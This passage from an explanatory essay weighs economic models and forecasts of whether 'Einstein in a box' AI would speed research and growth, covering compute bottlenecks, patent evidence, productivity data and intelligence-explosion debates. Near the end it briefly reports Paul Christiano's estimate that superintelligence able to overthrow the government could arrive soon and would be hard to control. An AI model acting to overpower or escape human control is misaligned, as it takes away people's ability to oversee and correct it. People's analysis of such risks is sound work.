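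They consider how research could matter much more if AI improved AI. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more artificial researchers, who could then find still better algorithms. If only researchers' effort mattered, they think this loop would have about an even chance of sustaining itself. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. If effort and experiments replace each other no more easily than labour and capital do in American factories, the loop would stop before making AI ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how easily effort and experiments replace each other in AI research.

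### What a company would ask a genius

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, model a manager who decides which questions go to whom. The questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and the company knows the answer to the one in the middle. Routine workers guess from the known answer, and their guesses get worse with distance. Geniuses work out the exact answer to any question, but the cost of doing so rises with the square of the distance. AI geniuses do the same at a higher cost, and there is no limit to their number. At distance d from the known answer, the value of each reply is

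routine worker: 1 − d/q

human genius: 1 − ηd²

AI genius: 1 − η′d²

Beyond the distance q, a routine worker's guess is so unreliable that the company does better to do nothing. Taking q as 0.25, η as 1 and η′ as 2 gives these values:

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

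Before AI arrives, the manager sends the few human geniuses to questions at a distance of about 0.25, where routine workers can't help and answers are still fairly easy to find. Once AI geniuses are available, the human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their advantage over AI is largest. AI takes over the middle distances and many questions that nobody used to answer. Routine workers keep the easy questions at first, because the company has not changed its habits. Later the manager notices that AI is better at those too, and the routine workers lose their jobs.

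The model explains who would do which work but explains little about growth, because each answer helps with one decision and does not add to what the company knows. It also assumes that a genius's answer is always right, so nobody spends time checking it. Agrawal and Gans drop that assumption in a separate essay, which Wladawsky-Berger describes. They write that if cheap geniuses arrive before companies can test the geniuses' proposals, much of the new capacity "sits idle". A plan may look persuasive on paper and then fail because the data were poor or the staff did not follow it. Companies have to run trials to find this out, and they may keep the results from their competitors, which slows everyone else down.

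Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a published comment on the model, suggests that well-defined problems are one thing that would be scarce once genius is plentiful. Turning a messy need into a task for AI means specifying the job, supplying the data, checking the result and making somebody responsible for it. Garicano calls the cost of this work the "packaging cost". If a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of those it receives, each attempt is worth $80 on average. Companies will then keep finding new work for AI if packaging costs $60 per attempt, but not if it costs $90, however cheap the AI becomes.

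Garicano uses radiology to show how little a good benchmark score can change. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI was beating them on some benchmarks. Yet in 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs. Real scans vary more than test images, somebody has to take legal responsibility, and much of the job is managing patients. However, Garicano treats packaging costs as fixed, and AI could lower them by writing specifications and checking data itself, though it would have more trouble taking legal responsibility.

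### Does intelligence run out of things to work on?

Kording and Marinescu (2025), a neuroscientist and an economist, make the clearest case for a limit in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers work that people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers work that needs a person or machine on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they take a great deal of thought. AI could eventually do everything in the intelligence sector. That sector may be large, since about 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

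The intelligence and physical sectors combine in the same way as thinking and experiments in a laboratory. For example, better teaching materials help a class, but pupils still need a teacher and a room, and those who had only remote lessons during the pandemic did worse. So each addition of intelligence raises output by less than the one before if physical production stays the same.

In the main simulation, automation first raises wages, because the whole economy becomes more productive. Wages later fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages instead rise throughout the period of automation and then level off.

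The limit on how much intelligence can raise output depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors, which nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu borrow a figure for labour and capital in manufacturing, and describe several of their other numbers as illustrative. An earlier version of the borrowed estimate, which Erdil and Barnett also use, was 0.7. With that value and equal weights for the two sectors, unlimited intelligence would make output about five times as large. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation in which replacing all cognitive labour, again half of the economy's inputs, raises output by only 19%. The same formula gives that result with an elasticity of about 0.2.

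They also cite evidence that cleverer people are not proportionately more successful, and that among the very highest earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. This is weak evidence about AI, because people vary within a narrow range, as Pinker said of IQ, and pay also depends on luck and bargaining.

A more basic difficulty is how to define the "physical" sector. The podcast Justified Posteriors, in its notes to an interview with Marinescu, raises the possibility of renaming it the sector that machines can't automate. Under that name, the main result is nearly true by definition, because whatever machines can't do will hold back the rest. The important question is how long the physical sector stays hard to automate. Robots have improved far more slowly than language models, but designing them is intellectual work that cheap intelligence might speed up. Kording and Marinescu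 allow for this when they write that technical progress may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones.

### Are ideas what the economy lacks?

Nobody observes β directly, so the value of 3 used in these calculations is an inference. Bloom and colleagues saw research effort rise while productivity growth stayed flat, and concluded that ideas were getting harder to find. But anything else that slowed productivity growth would also raise their estimate of β.

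This inference combines two steps that Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) examine separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of American companies from 1977 to 2021 to test whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

Research seems to be at least as productive as it used to be. Companies obtain more patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research than they did in the 1970s. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research spending by 10% later obtained about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s the figure was 4.6%. Counts of highly cited and breakthrough patents do not show a general decline either. Earlier studies found a decline partly because they looked at manufacturers and publicly traded companies, whose share of patents has shrunk.

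The link between patents and growth also persisted. When a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. But the growth that patenting companies had in common, regardless of their own patents, peaked in the early 1990s and was back at its 1977 level by the 2010s.

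The study does not identify the cause. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the research organisation where Goldschlag works, suggests three possible causes: new methods spread more slowly from the best companies to the rest, an ageing population starts fewer businesses, and established companies use regulation and political connections to keep competitors out. If these are the real obstacles, many more ideas from AI might not bring a productivity boom. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* also places the problem in markets, where innovative companies struggle to win customers from weaker rivals.

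Another study of Census data, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), also concludes that ideas are not getting harder to find. Trammell explains James Bessen's view with the example of Amazon. Inventing an online shop can make someone a billionaire, but if customers would otherwise have been almost as happy at Walmart, most of that wealth is transferred from rivals rather than newly created. As companies direct more of their research at taking business from rivals, that research can be very profitable for each company but add little to total output.

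The patent evidence covers only some ideas, and other kinds may have become harder to find. Companies that expect to grow may also spend more on research and file more patents, which would make the link look stronger than it is. Sales per worker can rise because a patent lets a company charge more, without any gain in what it produces. The common slowdown could also be a problem with ideas, because companies may now learn less from one another's discoveries, as Fort and colleagues suggest.

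The number of new ideas is also different from the growth rate of ideas. A company with 100 patents that adds ten has increased its stock by 10%, while one with 1,000 that adds ten has increased it by 1%. Patents per dollar can therefore hold steady while the same research produces a shrinking percentage gain, and β concerns the percentage gain. Fort and colleagues say that their results do not show that an extra research dollar raises the growth rate of ideas.

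*The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026) reports that growth in output per hour in US manufacturing fell from about 3.5% a year between 1987 and 2007 to almost nothing between 2010 and 2022. The slowdown affected both leading and lagging companies. Either a shortage of ideas or something slowing the whole economy would have that effect, so this research does not settle the dispute.

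This dispute affects how much the boxed Einstein could raise productivity. If β is really 1 and a separate problem has been taking a fixed amount off productivity growth every year, a lasting tenfold rise in research would eventually make productivity ten times as high, instead of about twice. If the problem is instead that only a third of the growth in ideas ever reaches the wider economy, the gain is back to about 2.15 times, and getting existing ideas into use would be worth as much as finding new ones. "Ideas are not the bottleneck" can therefore be very good or fairly bad news about AI research, depending on whether the bottleneck takes away a fixed amount of growth or a share of it.

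### Why the world looks the same

In July 2026, many people Smith knew were surprised that such capable AI had hardly changed daily life. In Noahpinion, he quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who found the world "weirdly unchanged" and described someone at a conference who would have expected AI this capable to bring much faster economic growth. Teslo blames governance and other frictions, which fits what Agrawal and Gans expect of companies. Others, such as Chollet, suspect that extra intelligence has little left to add.

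Smith thinks AI could raise productivity a great deal even if Chollet is right, and describes three ways this could happen. One is through quantity. Birth rates limit the number of human minds, but a society can keep building data centres and robots for as long as it is willing to invest. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in the middle of any city. In the textbook formula, it means more capital (K) and a greater weight on capital (α), so it could produce another industrial revolution without any new scientific ideas. It would also strengthen the loop between output and research.

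Another route is know-how that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, Smith writes, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody, even at Zeiss, fully knows how the company does it, because the skill consists of countless small tricks. Each employee knows different ones, and many don't realise they are doing anything special. A rival therefore can't steal the method by hacking a computer or hiring a few engineers. Smith thinks Chinese companies lead in refining rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, for much the same reason, since they have spent four decades collecting tricks.

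AI might help companies accumulate small improvements faster. A refinery could put sensors on its equipment and give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do. The AI would look for patterns and suggest small changes. Many would fail, but the plant would keep the ones that worked and try again. Companies that had fallen behind could catch up, which would directly address the slow spread of methods that Economic Innovation Group describes. Smith says none of this requires unusual intelligence, only the ability to process enormous amounts of data quickly.

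This is a plausible way to raise output, but it is slower than reading a manual. The AI in an American refinery would watch American workers, who don't know the Chinese tricks, so it would have to rediscover them through experiments in a real plant, each of which might spoil a batch. Recording the tricks could also make them easier to steal, since Zeiss's best protection is that there is nothing to copy. Smith accepts that companies might innovate less if they could not keep their methods secret.

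The third route uses patterns too complicated for a textbook, which Smith calls "cloud laws". It is the most speculative route and the only one that depends on new science. The other two would work with an AI no cleverer than a good engineer. An AI that can only converse would not be enough for either, because both need machines, sensors and someone willing to change how a factory runs.

### What the productivity figures can show

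Official statistics do not yet show a boom. US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). That is almost exactly the 1988–2022 average and well below the roughly 3% of the computer boom in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The 2025 figure also predates the mathematical results of 2026 and the models that produced them, so it doesn't measure those models' effect on the economy.

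A single quarter is a poor guide to the productivity trend. An annual rate of 1.8% means output per hour rose by about 0.45% in three months, so a later revision of 0.25 percentage points to that quarterly figure would move the annual rate by about one percentage point. Productivity also tends to rise when demand is strong, because companies get more out of the staff and machines they already have. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure designed to remove this effect.

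It takes a surprisingly long time to detect a small improvement. Suppose productivity growth typically strays 1.5 points from its average in any one year for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. For a lasting rise of b points to stand out clearly, economists would need about

(2 × 1.5 / b)²

years of data. A rise of half a point would take 36 years, a rise of one point nine years, and a rise of three points a single year. The figures up to 2025 are therefore good evidence against a jump to 10% growth like the one in the first example, and almost no evidence against a modest effect.

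Early use of a new technology can lower measured productivity, an effect the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. If five of a company's 100 workers spend a year redesigning how it operates, their hours count as labor but the new way of working doesn't count as output, so measured productivity falls by 5%. It rises later, when the redesign increases output. The J-curve is a good reason for patience, but people could use it to excuse any disappointing technology, so it needs support from evidence about particular companies.

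The evidence on AI's economic effects is mixed. Baily and colleagues list experiments in which AI made call-centre workers 14% more productive and helped programmers finish a task about 56% faster. They also cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings. Both findings can be true, since a programmer who finishes early may still have to wait for a colleague to review the code. The experiments and the survey involved much weaker AI than the models of late 2026.

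Even in the long run, economic statistics would understate some of AI's achievements. The US national accounts generally value research that a company does for its own use at what it cost, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count for no more than a failed attempt that cost the same. The statistics can also miss the value of new products. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only horses. Its measured output can grow without limit as it produces more of them, but perhaps no number of horses would be worth as much to someone as what an ordinary American can buy today.

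The idea production function also leaves out the delay between a discovery and its use. A new material needs a factory and a new drug needs trials, so even a tenfold increase in research during 2026 could leave productivity growth near its usual rate for several years.

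## How forecasts of transformative AI use the thought experiment

Forecasts of transformative AI can differ by decades without contradicting one another, because forecasters are predicting different events. Some predict when a machine will reason as well as people do, others when research will speed up, and others when the economy will grow much faster. Someone could be right to predict both that a machine will reach this level in 2028 and that economic growth will never exceed 10% a year.

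### When the machine arrives

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence was two to three years away, or about 2028 to 2029. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he uses the Einstein test to judge whether a system qualifies. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis's estimate earlier in 2026 was three to five years, although news outlets disagree about some of his previous figures. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he gave the longer estimate in June. The midpoint of his range therefore fell from four years to two and a half in about four months.

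Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that on 25 November Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. This is a much lower standard than the Einstein-in-a-box test, because discovering relativity is beyond what people can typically do.

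In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little, including AI researchers and people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Company leaders, who have an interest in making AI sound imminent, were only slightly too optimistic. Reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. This is a good reason to take forecasts of capability seriously, but it is little evidence about forecasts of growth, because Todd scored progress in AI and not its effect on output.

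### When research or growth takes off

Amodei forecasts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology research into five to ten years, counted from when his "country of geniuses" exists. If it existed in 2028, that period would end between 2033 and 2038. Hassabis expects AI to have ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. His forecast covers society as a whole, so no single statistic could show whether he was right.

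Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, has made a forecast that is easier to check. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, quote him as saying in May that the economy would probably be twice its current size in five or six years. That requires growth of about 12 to 15% a year.

The economist Daron Acemoglu is at the other extreme. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI could profitably affect within the decade, about 4.6%, by the average saving on that work, about 14.4%:

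0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066.

Acemoglu's calculation counts savings on existing work and leaves out new discoveries, so the Einstein-in-a-box idea has little bearing on it. The estimated savings also came from experiments with much weaker AI than today's. Acemoglu and Amodei could both be right if AI made a century's worth of discoveries but the resulting products took more than ten years to reach the market.

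### What companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter instead infer growth from what technology companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts put the total at $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. If the companies are behaving sensibly, they must expect the equipment to earn back its cost. Wachter and Wachter then ask how much more productive AI must have become for the spending just to break even.

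The calculation treats all of the companies' equipment as AI capital and assumes that a quarter of it wears out each year. Spending $155 billion a year would therefore maintain a stock worth 155/0.25, or $620 billion. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of x, the companies have to replace one year's wear on the old stock, make the stock x times as large, and then replace three years' wear on the larger stock. They spend $2,452 billion in total from 2024 to 2027, so

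620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x] = 2,452,

which gives an x of about 2.7. The AI sector produced about 3% of US output before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5% to the total.

The model then allows for two more booms of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance.

| Further booms by 2030 | Assumed probability | Total added to output | AI sector's share of output |
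|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter call the last case "singularity". Spread evenly over the seven years from 2024 to 2030, it adds about 6.8% a year. With ordinary growth of 2%, the average would still be below 10%, though growth could be faster in single years.

The probability-weighted average of the three cases is 26%. This assumes that each boom has a 50% chance, a figure chosen because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. If each had a 20% chance instead, the average would fall to 12%. The 50% assumption is tempting because AI forecasts are so uncertain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2060 to about 2028 in four years. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the estimated chance that machines would outperform people at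 every task by 2047 was 50%.

The factor of 2.7 measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong, as they were in the late 1990s when telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Each AI company may also be spending as if it will win a market that it will have to share. The estimate is therefore strong evidence that companies with a great deal to lose expect a large effect, but weaker evidence that the effect will occur.

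The method also does not measure genius, because a data centre can pay for itself by doing routine work such as answering customers' emails. To compare their results with Amodei's forecast, Wachter and Wachter treat his country of geniuses as 300 million extra office workers who each produce the average $175,000 a year. These workers would add $52 trillion a year, more than the entire US economy produces now, and that figure excludes anything the geniuses might discover. Reaching it would take about three further booms, one more than the singularity case.

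### Multiplying the links

An example with invented numbers shows how the three kinds of forecast fit together. Suppose somebody gives these probabilities for the years up to 2036:

- 0.6 that a machine reasons as well as a top scientist
- 0.5 that research then becomes at least three times as fast, given such a machine
- 0.2 that the economy then grows by more than 10% a year, given both of the above

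The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06. This person thinks a boxed Einstein is more likely than not, but sees only a 6% chance of getting one that leads to explosive growth.

| Link that becomes certain | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| The machine exists | 10% |
| The machine speeds up research | 12% |
| Faster research leads to growth above 10% | 30% |

Confirming the last link would raise the forecast most because that link is the least likely. If a model passed the Einstein test tomorrow, the forecast would rise only from 6% to 10%, unless the result also changed the forecaster's mind about the other links. Good evidence that factories and hospitals could quickly use new discoveries would raise it more.

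An enthusiast about AI can also expect less growth than a sceptic. If the enthusiast answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, the answers multiply to 3.6%, while a sceptic who answers 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 gets 8%. The two would probably argue mostly about the first number, although their difference on the third affects the result far more.

The chain covers only growth that comes through faster research. In the example, there is a 70% chance that the machine never arrives or does not speed up research enough. If the economy still has a 5% chance of growing that fast in those cases, for instance because robots take over ordinary work, the total rises from 6% to 9.5%. The deadline also matters, because a machine that arrived in 2034 would have only two years to affect everything else.

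### A box with its own laboratory

AI research suits a confined AI unusually well because the experiments run on computers. Unlike a boxed physicist, a boxed AI researcher can run its own experiments by changing a training method, training a small model and measuring the result. If this work produces a better AI researcher, the process can repeat. Forecasters call this repeated improvement an intelligence explosion, or a software intelligence explosion if the stock of computer chips stays the same.

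The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. It predicts that within a year of fully automating coding, AI would be "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" (quoted in Reed, 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*). The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has described an extreme version, in which AI takes months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries.

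Recent estimates vary widely. In the interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo thinks AI research will more likely than not be fully automated in 2027, and gives a software intelligence explosion a better than even chance within three years. Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gives it 10 to 20%. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says he now expects superintelligence by 2030, although he has spent a year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn makes them less useful.

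The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power as well as ideas, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains. The idea production function shows why this matters. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Research input then rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

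growth rate of A = δ × A^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters call the ratio λ/β "r" and ask whether r is above 1.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is two thirds, so r is 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 0.8 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take a little over two years.

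If experiments contribute two thirds of progress and thinking one third, and the number of chips available for experiments is fixed, λ falls to one third and r to 0.5. Each doubling then takes about 1.26 times as long as the one before, and the same thousandfold improvement takes more than 17 years. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this adjustment using figures from AI laboratories and gets an r below 1.

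There may be ways around the shortage. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that an explosion could still happen despite the limit on experiments and the months it can take to train a new model. More efficient software, for example, can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. But some improvements only show their value in very large models. Tom Davidson, who expects an explosion, concedes in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that this could "very plausibly" prevent one. Researchers could learn more by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing their progress, as the forum post proposes.

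AI also has to be able to do the research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in a first test of open-ended AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked results and its abilities on open-ended tasks. This is evidence that an explosion has not already begun, but it is weaker evidence about 2028 because people have often underestimated the next year's models.

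### Would it know how to act outside?

Tom Reed thinks that even if machines took over all AI research, this would not quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. He draws on Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated AI could keep improving its score on a test of running a company without becoming any better at running one.

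Reed's argument starts from the need for practice. A language model can learn programming from text because the code programmers write is the work itself. For most other jobs, text only describes the work or comments on it. Reed compares learning those jobs from text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner gets more out of each example but still needs examples to learn from.

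Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap. A system that has never seen the real task cannot tell whether its simulation is accurate. Some information doesn't exist yet, because customers reveal which product they prefer only when offered a choice. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark.

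Forethought reports that Davidson answers this kind of objection by separating what a system has learned from how it learns. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero can train a network to master either game. Similarly, the human brain evolved among hunters but can learn string theory. The AI in the data centre would therefore not have to practise every job, but it would have to find a way to learn from as few examples as a person needs. It could collect the examples afterwards. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras for four months, they would record more than 300 years of work. Davidson expects AI to learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

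Davidson does expect delays. Today's models are good at AI research partly because people have written millions of explanations of current methods. Nobody will have explained a method that an AI has just invented, so the AI may understand its own discovery poorly. He points out that people now understand general relativity much better than Einstein did in 1917. But he would be surprised if such problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

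Davidson's reply works well for skills that people can demonstrate, but Reed's argument is stronger where results take a long time to appear. The 300 years of recordings would be a thousand four-month pieces, none of which could show how a decision turned out five years later. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, for which both men were interviewed, reports Reed's view that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, the first attempt to use the recordings would fail. Many small delays of this kind could add several years.

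A few years' delay would matter a great deal to a forecast for 2030 but little to one for 2050. Such a delay also offers more reassurance about jobs than about safety, because an AI would not need to know how to run a restaurant to overpower people. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance that, unless development slows, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling such a system, even if all its training had taken place inside a data centre.

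### Growth without an explosion of intelligence

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect explosive growth but don't think it needs an intelligence explosion. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they found it plausible that the world economy would grow about ten times as fast as it does now if AI could replace most human labour, but they were not confident that it would. Besiroglu has compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when railways, factories, trade and much else mattered as well as engines.

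Their main reason is one that Smith also gives: an economy can build more machines but cannot build more people. If machines could do all the work, the growth rate would be

s × (Y/K) − d,

where s is the share of output that the economy reinvests, Y/K is yearly output per dollar of machines, and d is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose $100 of machines produces $80 of goods a year, the economy reinvests half of that, and a quarter of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by $40 − $25 = $15, or 15% a year, without a single new idea. If the machines produced only $60 a year, growth would fall to 5%. Explosive growth therefore depends heavily on how cheap and durable the machines are.

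This agrees with Erdil and Barnett's argument that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work. It also explains why Erdil can doubt a sudden explosion and still expect enormous changes. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Kapoor and colleagues also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast the transformation happens. They place themselves between those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to protect existing institutions from AI. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet.

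Medicine is their main example. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials but think the discussion should then turn to which tests computers could replace and how regulators could work differently. They would try to raise the last number in the invented chain, not only estimate it.

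The two positions are compatible in the long run, but they differ over how long institutions can hold back a technology that would make its users much richer. Erdil and Besiroglu can point to competition, since a country or company that automates its work could outgrow those that refuse. Kapoor and colleagues can point to self-driving cars, which still meet resistance although they are safer than human drivers. However, one industry in a few countries is weak evidence, and the pressure to adopt AI would be far greater if rivals were growing at 15% a year.

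### Obstacles from 2023

In 2023 Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang published *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. They defined transformative AI by its observed effect on productivity. They argued mainly that the hardest remaining problems would limit growth, however well AI did on the easier ones. Several of the obstacles they listed have since been overcome.

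Ramani and Wang saw money as one obstacle. They warned that using ten times as much computing power would require spending hundreds of billions of dollars more on hardware. The five companies in the Wachter and Wachter study now expect to spend more than that in a single year, although it is not yet clear whether they will earn it back. Ramani and Wang also cited research on problems that seemed especially hard for the transformer, the design behind most language models. The proofs of 2026 make it hard to believe that weak reasoning is still the main obstacle.

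The shortage of data is now less serious, but it remains. Ramani and Wang cited a warning that good text could run out by 2026. Forethought accepts that limited data has reduced the gains from training on more text, but notes that new techniques, such as rewarding models for solving problems, have kept progress going. These techniques take work, and Reed quotes Wang's later observation that each increase in scale used to bring several new abilities at once, but "now we put in the work to unlock each one".

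Other obstacles remain. Much human knowledge is unwritten, and AI companies depend on scarce experts to design training tasks. Ramani and Wang doubted that growth could accelerate greatly unless machines became better at handling physical objects, and gave tying shoelaces as an example of a task that was easy for people but hard for robots. Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.
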